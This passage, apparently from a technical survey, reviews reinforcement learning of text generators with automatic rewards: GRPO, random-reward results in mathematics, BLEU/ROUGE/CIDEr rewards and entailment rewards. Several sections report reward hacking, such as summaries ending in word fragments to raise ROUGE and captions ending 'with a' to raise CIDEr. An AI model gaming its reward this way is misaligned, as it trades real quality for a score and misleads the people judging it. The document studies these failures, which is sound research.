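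The main advantage of GRPO is that it doesn't need a critic, the second network that its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains to estimate the expected reward. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which requires generating more text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with other methods.

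The rewards within a group also have to differ. If every output scores the same, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that input. Unsmoothed BLEU would be a problem here partly because it gives many outputs a score of zero.

GRPO also uses PPO's clipping, which discourages large changes in token probabilities. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model generated the output. Once this ratio leaves a fixed range in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, for example, a token with a positive advantage and an initial probability of 0.01 gains nothing from an increase beyond 0.012.

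Standard GRPO includes a KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, but some developers now leave it out. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, describes training without the penalty on mathematics, using a fixed rule to check the answer. Such a rule is presumably harder to exploit than ROUGE or a learned reward, so the penalty is less necessary.

The standard GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each output, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. *OR Else* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that corrects the bias towards longer responses and uses fewer tokens as a result.

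### Does the reward explain the gains in translation?

In 2019, Choshen and colleagues questioned whether BLEU is the reason a model improves after training on it. They suspected that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more confident in words it already prefers, whatever the reward.

They first ran a simulation with word probabilities from a real translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. The reward was 2 for the one correct token, 1 for the ten tokens the model initially ranked highest, and 0 for all others. REINFORCE made the correct token the most likely one within 100,000 steps only if that token had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number they estimated for a real training run. In their real translation system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the reference word ranked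 fourth or lower about half the time.

The model's probability distribution over possible next words became more concentrated. In the real system, average entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, and it can occur even with a constant reward.

This is surprising, because the average REINFORCE update for a constant reward is zero. If a word has a probability of 0.9, the model samples it in nine steps out of ten on average, and each time training raises its score a little. In the remaining step, the model samples another word, and training lowers the first word's score by nine times as much. These changes cancel out over many samples, but a translation model rarely meets the same context more than a few times. In five samples, there is a 59% chance that the model draws only the likely word, in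 which case training makes that word even more likely.

Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English system with BLEU as the reward, which raised its test score from 30.31 to 30.73. Training with a constant reward of 1 for every output, which gives no information about quality, raised the score almost as much, to 30.72.

If this were true in general, it would be bad news for preference learning too, since a model would be stuck with what it learned in supervised training. Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore repeated the comparison in two settings. In one, they trained a model on translated TED talks and continued with rewards on the same kind of text. In the other, the model had learned from general WMT data and had to adapt to TED talks. These are its BLEU scores on TED talks, with a search that keeps the five best partial translations at each step:

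| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model before any rewards | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE with the average reward as baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Best version of REINFORCE | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Within the same domain, informative rewards added only about 0.5 BLEU, or about 1.0 if the system always chose the most likely next word. In the new domain, they added as much as 4.5 with REINFORCE and 6.7 with minimum risk training. The baseline alone added almost 2 points there, which suggests that discouraging bad translations matters a great deal.

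A constant reward did not reproduce these gains. It made the model worse at the usual learning rate and added 0.09 BLEU on average at a tenth of that rate. In the new domain, it made the distribution more peaked than any of the informative rewards did but didn't improve the translations, so peakiness can't explain the large gains.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Choshen and colleagues tested a model on the kind of data it had already learned from and found a gain of about 0.4 BLEU, close to what Kiegeland and Kreutzer found in the same situation. The reward clearly matters when a model has more to learn, but in these tests the model had little left to learn, so a side effect of training could produce a gain of similar size. It is unclear why a constant reward helped in one case and hardly at all in the other, although differences in learning rates and other settings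 may be responsible.

The adaptation result still gives little reason to use BLEU as a reward, because computing BLEU requires references, and supervised training on the new domain's references reached 29.38, better than any of the reward methods. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU to simulate human ratings, which someone could give without writing a reference.

### Random rewards and mathematics

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question in reasoning models, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each answer received a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. A constant reward would have had no effect, because every advantage in GRPO would then be zero. With random rewards, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct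 answers were rewarded and 24.1 when the reward was for matching a wrong answer.

Random rewards usually did not help Meta's Llama 3 or the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, however, and sometimes made them worse. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition whose questions were newer than any of the models. The other rewards changed accuracy on it by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

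Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, although it could not run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attributed this to clipping, which can favour behaviour that is already common. If the limit is 1.2 times a token's starting probability, a token that starts at 0.9 is never held back, because it would have to rise above 1 to exceed the limit. Random rewards push the probabilities of common and rare tokens up and down, but rare tokens reach their limit quickly, so clipping stops more of their upward pushes.

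Other researchers blamed the benchmark. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama 3.1 8B only 3.8%, which suggests that many of them were in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a follow-up with newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers led to a rapid collapse.

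*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that random rewards with clipping mainly reduce the model's entropy, much like the peakiness effect in translation. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It argues that stronger models produce fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. The paper adds that its training problems do not appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but Qwen could still have seen the test problems.

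Reasoning in code can't fully explain why spurious rewards work either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never reasoned in code. Even where random rewards work, they are not an especially good choice. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), they did worse than three other rewards that also used no correct answers, such as agreement with the model's own most common answer.

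These results mean that any claim about an automated text score needs stronger evidence. If a model does better on a test after training with BLEU or an entailment reward, it may have learned something from the score, or training may have brought out a habit it already had. A control run with random rewards can distinguish these explanations, and Shao and colleagues recommend testing new rewards on several model families. Few of the early studies of BLEU and ROUGE rewards included a random-reward control.

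*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the starting model matters. It compares two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after training had begun on a more selective mix of data. Both versions learned from the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. Memorised test questions can't explain the difference, because the problems were synthetic, and neither can answer quality, which was the same for both.

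The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and accuracy still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

The best runs in these experiments were far better than the average. In the comparison with shared answers, one run took the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the mean gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Random rewards can evidently uncover abilities that a model already has, but only unreliably, and a developer would need some correct answers to find out which run had succeeded.

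## What n-gram rewards improved and what they damaged

Training on an n-gram score usually raised that score, but only some of the early researchers also asked people to judge the text. In translation, raters at Google saw no improvement. In summarisation, raters found that the model with the best ROUGE score produced by far the least readable summaries. People preferred image captions from models trained this way, but in a later study nearly half of the captions from one such model broke off mid-phrase.

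### Gains on one score and on the others

Ranzato and colleagues compared MIXER with ordinary next-word training on three tasks. These are the results when each model simply chose the most likely word at every step:

| Task | Score | Next-word training | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 29.16 |

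The MIXER paper reported no human ratings, but it printed some of the headlines. One article began with the Greek prime minister's warning that the country risked bankruptcy unless it took radical extra measures to fix its finances. The next-word model's headline made little sense. MIXER's was clearer, but it stated that Greece "does not take radical measures". This turns a warning about what might happen into a fact, a kind of error ROUGE cannot detect.

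On headlines, training on ROUGE lowered BLEU, but training on BLEU raised ROUGE-2 to 15.1. A likely reason is that this version of ROUGE-2 measured only recall, so padding could lower BLEU but not ROUGE-2.

Rennie and colleagues made a fuller comparison for captions, with two further scores. CIDEr compares a caption with several human captions of the same image and gives less weight to n-grams that occur in the captions of many different images. METEOR matches word stems and synonyms as well as exact words. They trained the same model on each score in turn:

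| Training | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr reward | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| BLEU reward | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| METEOR reward | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

Each score was highest for the model trained on it. Training on METEOR lowered the other three scores below their levels before reinforcement learning. Training on CIDEr gave the best overall results, and rewards that combined several scores did no better. On the official test server for COCO, the standard captioning dataset, a combination of four CIDEr-trained models scored 114.7 on CIDEr, up from the previous best of 104.9.

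CIDEr has remained a common reward. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* used it in 2024 for the second stage of training, on the grounds that it agrees better with human judgement than other captioning scores.

A rise in all four scores is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because they all compare a caption's words with the same human captions. A model that learns typical caption wording will score higher on all four.

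### Higher BLEU without better translations

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a much larger scale, with 36 million sentence pairs for English–French and 5 million for English–German. They first trained Google's translation system on next-word prediction and then refined it with GLEU as the reward, while keeping some next-word training. For English–French, the first stage took about six days on 96 graphics processors and the refinement about three more days.

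Averaged over eight models, BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French. For English–German it fell slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development set, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training.

They then asked people fluent in both languages to rate French translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each neural system in this test was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of eight models:

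| Translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, next-word training only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, refined with the reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues gave three possible reasons why the ratings did not improve. The sample of 500 sentences was fairly small, the gain of 0.81 BLEU may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people consider a good translation.

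In the same table, the change from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU would have added only about 0.14 points, which could easily be lost in the noise. The result gives no sign that the reward helped, but it doesn't show that the reward was useless either.

Later evidence suggests that BLEU itself was part of the problem. For *Beyond BLEU*, translators scored 200 sentences per language from systems trained on next-word prediction, on BLEU or on a measure of similarity in meaning. The system trained on similarity scored highest in every language except Turkish, where it often repeated itself. The choice of reward can therefore make a difference that people notice, at least in sentences that the BLEU and similarity systems translate differently, which were the only ones scored.

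Wu and colleagues left the reward step out of their experiments on Google's production data because they doubted that it improved anything except BLEU. The models trained without it still made about 60% fewer translation errors than the phrase-based system Google was using at the time.

Other results for translation were also modest. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes a competition in which judges compared each system with a phrase-based one. An ensemble given minimum risk training scored 48.25, and one with ordinary training and similar automatic scores got 47.50. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concludes that reinforcement learning had produced some gains in isolated experiments but struggled to improve on stronger systems, which had newer architectures and extra training data from back-translation. In back-translation, a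 model translates target-language text into the source language to create more sentence pairs.

### Summaries that end in fragments

Paulus and colleagues found a much clearer conflict between an automatic score and human judgement. They trained summarisers on about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article:

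| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone produced the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst ratings. The damage went beyond style, since the summaries were also rated less relevant than those from next-word training. The mixed loss lost nearly half of the ROUGE-1 gain but received the best ratings, though only by about 0.3 points over next-word training on each scale.

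The paper's abstract is misleading on this point. It gives a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 for "our model" and then reports that people found the model's summaries higher in quality. The model trained on the reward alone got that score, but the good ratings went to the one trained with the mixed loss.

The most common fault in the reward-only summaries was a series of short, broken sentences at the end. For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, who had failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix, the reward-only summary began with two good sentences and ended with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the next-word model's summary and 44.00 for the one from the mixed loss.

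The ROUGE-L formula, 2L / (r + c), helps explain why a model would learn to do this. Each extra word adds 1 to the output's length c, and also adds 1 to the match length L if it extends the match. Adding a word therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of extending the match is more than half the current score. With ROUGE-L at 0.39, a chance of about 20% is enough. The references averaged around 50 tokens, so words such as "in" and "and" may often have reached that level, and they can count toward the match even when they aren't part of a sentence.

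Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. The same calculation applies to the balanced version of ROUGE-2, which weights precision and recall equally. At a score of about 0.16, adding a word raises the expected score if the 2-gram it creates has more than an 8% chance of matching, so including precision discourages padding less than one might expect.

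High ROUGE scores were also easy to get on this dataset without any training. In earlier work that Paulus and colleagues cite, copying the first three sentences of each article scored 39.2 on ROUGE-1. That is higher than the score of their next-word model and not far below that of their mixed-loss model.

The mixed loss made the summaries readable, but they were still unreliable. The mixed-loss model's summary of the Button article avoided the fragments but stated that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the team-mates are Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg, and the 11 races are those since they collided in Belgium.

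### Captions that people preferred

Captioning produced the best evidence that people can like the results of training on automatic scores. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) argued that a captioning metric should give high scores to captions that people consider good, and only to those. A metric that works well on ordinary captions can still give high scores to bad ones, because training may lead the model to captions that no person would write.

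Their example was SPICE, a score that converts captions into graphs of objects, attributes and relations, then compares the graphs. SPICE agreed well with human ratings of existing captions, but when Liu and colleagues trained a model on it alone, the captions became long and repetitive. Given a picture of a fire engine, the model described a double-decker bus "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus", and continued until it reached the 30-word limit. Grammar has little effect on the score. *A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (2021) adds that SPICE accepts duplicates, so a model can state the same fact several times.

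Liu and colleagues combined SPICE and CIDEr, weighted equally, into a reward they called SPIDEr. They compared it with a weighted mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, the usual scores for COCO. Three people rated each caption for 492 images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the researchers counted the captions that most raters considered better than bad.

The figure for next-word training was 38%. Training on either reward did significantly better, and SPIDEr beat the mix of standard scores by 4 percentage points (p = 0.014), even though the mix gave higher results on every standard score. Captions written by people reached 87% in a separate check, far above all the models.

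Captioning may have benefited when Google's translations did not because a rough measure of quality is more useful when there are many obvious mistakes to correct. The captioning model began far below human quality, whereas Google's raters already gave the neural translations 4.46 points, compared with 4.82 for human translators.

*Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) reports that CIDEr and SPIDEr gave the best overall performance as rewards, but that SPICE, a component of SPIDEr, takes very long to compute. This makes training with SPIDEr slow, because every sampled caption needs a score.

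### Captions that stop after "with a"

CIDEr could reward captions that stopped mid-phrase. Rennie and colleagues found that fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains when they left the end-of-sentence marker out of the calculation. This happened even though their version of CIDEr had safeguards against such manipulation, including a penalty for the wrong length. Counting the marker as a word solved the problem for them, because the human captions contain n-grams such as "street" followed by the marker, and a caption that stops after "with a" can't match these.

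Other researchers still got unfinished captions. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained two models with the self-critical method, using CIDEr as the reward. The simpler model ended 46.4% of its captions with phrases such as "with a" or "on a". One, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1 on CIDEr, far above the average. The researchers had built on a public version of the code, which may have treated the end marker differently.

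*A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* attributes the endings to CIDEr's penalty for captions that are too short and the low weight it gives common phrases. A model can therefore add a few common words to bring a short caption closer to the expected length, and it loses little if they don't match.

Guo and colleagues measured how much these endings contributed by removing them and scoring the captions again. These are the results for their stronger model:

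| Captions | CIDEr | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word training only | 95.1 | 24.8 |
| CIDEr reward | 105.7 | 25.2 |
| CIDEr reward, broken endings removed | 100.8 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr reward, restricted word choice | 102.0 | 25.6 |

Nearly half of the gain in CIDEr came from the meaningless endings, so judging this model by CIDEr alone would have made the training look about twice as effective as it was. With the endings removed, CIDEr was still higher than before reinforcement learning, but METEOR was lower.

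The last row shows their remedy. During training, the model could choose a word only if that word and the three before it formed a sequence that occurred at least five times in the human captions. This reduced the average number of available words from more than 9,000 to 56 and eliminated the broken endings. It also made the captions more varied. About 78% did not appear word for word in the training data, compared with 59% for ordinary CIDEr training.

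Ten volunteers then compared captions from the restricted and ordinary models for 200 images. They preferred the restricted model 400 times and the ordinary one 251 times, and saw no real difference 349 times. They judged the ordinary captions at least as good in 60% of the comparisons, even though more than 40% of that model's captions for the validation images had broken endings. The text before the ending was probably often fine.

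Both the captions and the news summaries went wrong at the end of the text, where a model can add words without disturbing what it has already matched. This is a clear case of reward hacking. Readers can easily see that a sentence ending in "with a" is unfinished, but they may miss a false statement in a fluent summary.

### Length, coverage and search

Some gains look more solid, either because n-gram scores measure the improved property fairly well or because the improvement also shows up in other ways. One is in the length and completeness of translations. A translation that omits part of the source sentence usually misses n-grams in the reference, and one that repeats itself adds n-grams that do not match.

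Wu and colleagues had already dealt with these errors in another way. Their system generates several candidate translations and ranks them by probability, which favours short ones, so they added a correction for length and a penalty for leaving source words untranslated. On the English–French development set, the best settings raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 for the model with next-word training, but only from 32.0 to 32.2 for the refined model.

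Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the refined model had already learned to translate the whole sentence without adding too much. Refinement added 1.7 BLEU without the corrections but only 0.8 with them, so about half of the gain from the reward was real but could be achieved much more easily by adjusting two numbers in the search.

Models trained on rewards also depend less on beam search, which keeps several partial outputs at each step and is much slower than greedy generation. The captioning results below are from Rennie and colleagues, who chose the number of partial captions separately for each model. The translation results are from Kiegeland and Kreutzer, who kept five partial translations:

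| Task and training | Greedy | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Captions (CIDEr), next-word | 90.9 | 94.0 |
| Captions (CIDEr), CIDEr reward | 106.3 | 106.3 |
| Translation (BLEU), next-word, same domain | 33.49 | 34.12 |
| Translation (BLEU), minimum risk, same domain | 34.52 | 34.68 |
| Translation (BLEU), next-word, new domain | 19.74 | 20.35 |
| Translation (BLEU), minimum risk, new domain | 26.98 | 27.08 |

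Beam search raised the captioning model's score by 3.1 points before the model was trained on CIDEr, but did not raise it afterwards. In translation, minimum risk training reduced the benefit of beam search from about 0.6 BLEU to between 0.1 and 0.2. Models that generate complete texts during training apparently benefit less from comparing alternatives later.

The practical benefit was faster generation. Ranzato and colleagues found that MIXER with greedy generation beat the other methods with beam search on two of their three tasks, and was at least ten times faster than a next-word model that kept ten partial outputs during beam search. Beam search also improved MIXER's scores, by an amount that depended on the task.

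The largest gains came when a model had to adapt to a new kind of text, as the last two rows of the table show. Some of this gain probably came from learning the phrasing of the translators who worked on the TED talks in that test, since BLEU rewards matching their wording. This would be an improvement for a company that wants translations in its own established wording, but it doesn't show that the model understands the source text any better.

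Some evidence suggests that accuracy improves as well. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) studied hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source sentence. Hallucinations are more common when a model translates unfamiliar kinds of text. They traced hallucinations partly to exposure bias and found that minimum risk training can reduce them. They argue that this training can make a model more robust on unfamiliar text even when its scores on familiar text do not rise.

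## Textual entailment as a reward for factual consistency

BLEU and ROUGE scores barely change when a missing "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. A classifier for natural language inference (NLI) is built to detect such reversals. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither, which add up to 1.

In the stroke example, the premise would be "the drug did not reduce the risk of stroke". A good classifier should give "the drug did reduce the risk of stroke" a high probability of contradiction, and "stroke was just as likely with the medicine" a high probability of entailment. A reward equal to the entailment probability would therefore be higher for the true paraphrase, which GLEU penalised heavily.

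Entailment works in one direction only. "The astronauts landed in Florida" entails "the astronauts returned to Earth", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. This suits summaries, which may leave things out but should not add anything.

Factual consistency is different from truth. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 automatic consistency checks, counts a claim as inconsistent if the source does not support it, even if the claim is correct. A checker therefore does not need complete knowledge of the world, but an entailment reward also discourages accurate background information that the source does not support.

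### The reference or the source as premise

In an early use of entailment as a separate reward, the premise was the reference summary. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, computed the probability that the reference entails each sentence of the model's summary, averaged these probabilities, and corrected for length:

reward = average entailment probability × (tokens in summary / tokens in reference)

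They added the length factor because very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores. With a 50-token reference, a 10-token summary with an average probability of 0.95 earns 0.19, while a 50-token summary with an average of 0.6 earns 0.60. However, the formula has no upper limit, so it encourages overly long summaries instead. A 100-token summary with an average of 0.4 would earn 0.80.

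Pasunuru and Bansal argued that the article entails the reference, so it must also entail whatever the reference entails. They had tried using the full article as the premise, but this worked less well, most likely because their classifier had not been trained on such long texts. The argument depends on the references being accurate. Even then, the reward is low for a correct detail that is in the article but not in the reference.

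The measured effect on entailment was small. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the average entailment score rose from 27.2% to 29.0%. Training on ROUGE alone raised it to 28.2%, more than half of that gain.

The human ratings in this study cover only a model that combined the entailment reward with a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to important words. On 100 samples, raters preferred its summaries to an earlier system's by 55 to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability, and saw no difference in the rest. The ratings therefore don't measure how much the entailment reward contributed.

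When the source document is the premise, mistakes in the reference summaries no longer affect the reward, but the classifier has to handle an entire article.

### Sentence classifiers and whole documents

Most NLI training data consists of single sentences, and classifiers can make mistakes on longer texts. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) gave a classifier a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary. It returned an entailment probability of 0.91, although the document did not support the summary's last sentence.

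They then paired every document sentence with every summary sentence and kept the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence. The three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with the lowest score going to the unsupported sentence.

A reward must also be a single number, and the simplest version of the method averages the sentence scores, which gives 0.67 here. Deleting the bad sentence raises the average to 0.985. A model could also keep the bad sentence and add one copied from the document. If the copied sentence scored 0.99, the average would rise to 0.75 with the error still in place.

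Laban and colleagues used six collections of summaries, which people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent, to test different ways of splitting the texts. A classifier trained on one standard NLI dataset was 56.4% accurate on whole texts, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 73.5% when the classifier compared two document sentences at a time with one summary sentence and a small trained network combined the scores. A classifier with more varied training data already reached 72.1% on whole texts, and the best way of splitting them raised this only to 74.7%. Better training data can therefore correct much of the low accuracy on whole texts.

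Splitting an article into sentences also has a drawback, because a summary sentence may combine facts from several parts of the article, and then no single article sentence entails it.

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization*, found a similar effect of length. They tested the classifier on 377 pairs of summary sentences, each with one faithful and one unfaithful sentence. It ranked the faithful sentence higher in 89.8% of pairs when given only the relevant source sentence, but in 78.6% when given the whole article. Scoring each article sentence separately and taking the highest score gave 85.0%.

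The choice of classifier mattered even more. Two classifiers scored 90.2% and 89.9% on a standard NLI test, but the first ranked 89.8% of these pairs correctly and the second only 71.9%. Developers therefore can't rely on ordinary NLI test results to choose a reward.

Fabbri and colleagues used the sentence-by-sentence score as a reward in training a model to summarise answers from an online forum. The average entailment score rose from 48.1 to 56.7, and ROUGE hardly changed. When they combined the entailment reward with rewards for ROUGE and for covering a range of opinions, the average faithfulness rating from two human raters rose from 3.72 to 4.13 out of 5.

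### Reinforcement learning from entailment feedback

Roit and colleagues took the opposite approach in their method, reinforcement learning from entailment feedback (RLEF), and used a classifier large enough to process the whole article at once. The classifier came from *TRUE* and had 11 billion parameters. Its ROC AUC averaged 81.5 in tests on summaries, dialogue and paraphrases, meaning it would score a random consistent text higher than a random inconsistent one about 81.5% of the time. On one set of summaries of BBC articles, the figure was 77.9. Its performance declined for sources of more than 200 tokens, but less than one might expect.

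The summariser also had 11 billion parameters. Roit and colleagues first trained it to imitate the reference summaries in XSum, a dataset of about 200,000 BBC articles. Each reference is the article's opening sentence, which the model has to produce from the rest of the article. Journalists often put facts in the opening that they don't repeat, so a model trained this way learns to invent details.

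In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes a summary and receives a reward only at the last token. The reward is the logarithm of the entailment probability, log P. This is −0.01 for a probability of 0.99, −0.69 for 0.5 and −4.61 for 0.01, so a summary that the classifier confidently rejects costs far more than a doubtful one. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, ρ:

R = (1 − α) · log P(entailment) + α · log(ρ(y | x) / π(y | x))

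In theory, the best policy for this reward gives each summary a probability proportional to:

ρ(y | x) · P(entailment)^((1 − α)/α)

Roit and colleagues trained one model with α = 0.1 and another with α = 0.2, which correspond to the ninth and fourth powers of the entailment probability. If two summaries start out equally likely and have entailment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first should become about 198 times as likely as the second with α = 0.1, but only about 10 times with α = 0.2. The two runs also differed in how randomly the model sampled words, so α doesn't account for every difference between them.

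For comparison, they used the same classifier to remove unsupported references from the training data, which left 60% of the data, and trained another model on the rest in the ordinary way. People then judged summaries of 100 articles from each model. Three raters answered yes or no to questions about each summary, and had to answer no if there was even a slight problem. All figures except ROUGE-2 and length are percentages:

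| Summaries | Classifier: entailed | ROUGE-2 | Length in tokens | Raters: fully supported | Raters: main idea | Raters: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Ordinary training, filtered data | 74.5 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RLEF, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| RLEF, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 20.0 | 17.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
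| References | – | – | – | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

With α = 0.1, the share of summaries that the raters found fully supported doubled. This is much stronger evidence than a rise in the reward, and the increase is far larger than the margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. The score on a separate automatic check, which generates questions from the summary and compares the answers with the article, also rose from 41.1 to 54.8.

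Filtering the training data with the same classifier helped much less than reinforcement learning. A filter can only remove bad examples written by other people, whereas reinforcement learning penalises the model for its own mistakes.

ROUGE-2 fell by 2.8 points, but it is a poor guide to quality here because the raters found fewer than a quarter of the references fully supported. A model that stops inventing details will match such references less often. The model also did not learn to copy long passages. The share of its words that appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the measure of copied passage length remained low.

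The raters also thought that more of the summaries captured the main idea. The gain in conciseness is harder to interpret. The raters judged whether a summary contained unnecessary details but not whether useful ones were missing, so a model that leaves out risky details will do well on this measure.

### Errors that the classifier accepts

The classifier accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the model with α = 0.1, but the raters found only 56.6% fully supported. The gap was 38 points, up from almost 37 before reinforcement learning, when the figures were 63.9% and 27.3%. Training therefore raised real consistency about as much as the classifier's figure, and most of the gap arose because the classifier accepted too many summaries from the start, rather than from reward hacking.

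The classifier's leniency limits further progress. After training, it rejected about 5% of summaries, while the raters rejected about 43%. If the 100 rated articles are typical, the classifier already accepts almost nine in ten of the remaining faulty summaries, so more training on the same reward would do little to correct them.

Roit and colleagues inspected 39 summaries that most raters had found unsupported. In 28, the fault was a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title. One summary described Kevin O'Malley as the Irish ambassador, although the article did not mention his job. The classifier accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use facts learned in training as well as the article.

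In the tests for *TRUE*, even the best checks had already missed subtle errors. One source described "philately" as the English version of a French word coined by Georges Herpin. The three best checks all accepted a text that wrongly called "philately" a French word.

### Shorter summaries and missing details

An entailment reward also favours summaries that make fewer claims. If each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others, all the claims in a five-claim summary will be supported 59% of the time, compared with 73% for three and 90% for one. Nothing in the reward favours the extra claims, so only the KL penalty discourages the model from dropping them.

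To see what the model learned, Roit and colleagues compared its summaries of the same articles at different points in training. They examined 60 cases in which the classifier's decision changed, nearly always from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of these cases, the model had dropped a detail such as a time or place. In another 13, it had used a broader description, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". These changes are safe, but they make the summary less informative.

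In one case, an early summary reported that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after the death of a three-year-old boy. The later version dropped the reason for the arrests and gave the boy's age as four. The classifier rejected the first version and accepted the second. At least one of the ages must be wrong, but the omission alone may have been enough to change the result.

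These examples come from the more cautious run, with α = 0.2. With the same setting, a summariser of 220 million parameters cut its summaries to half the length of the references, while models of 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed summary length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model is better at assigning low probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the KL penalty more effective. The small model did less badly in another run with less random word choice, where its summaries averaged 17.7 tokens.

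### Entailment rewards and human preferences

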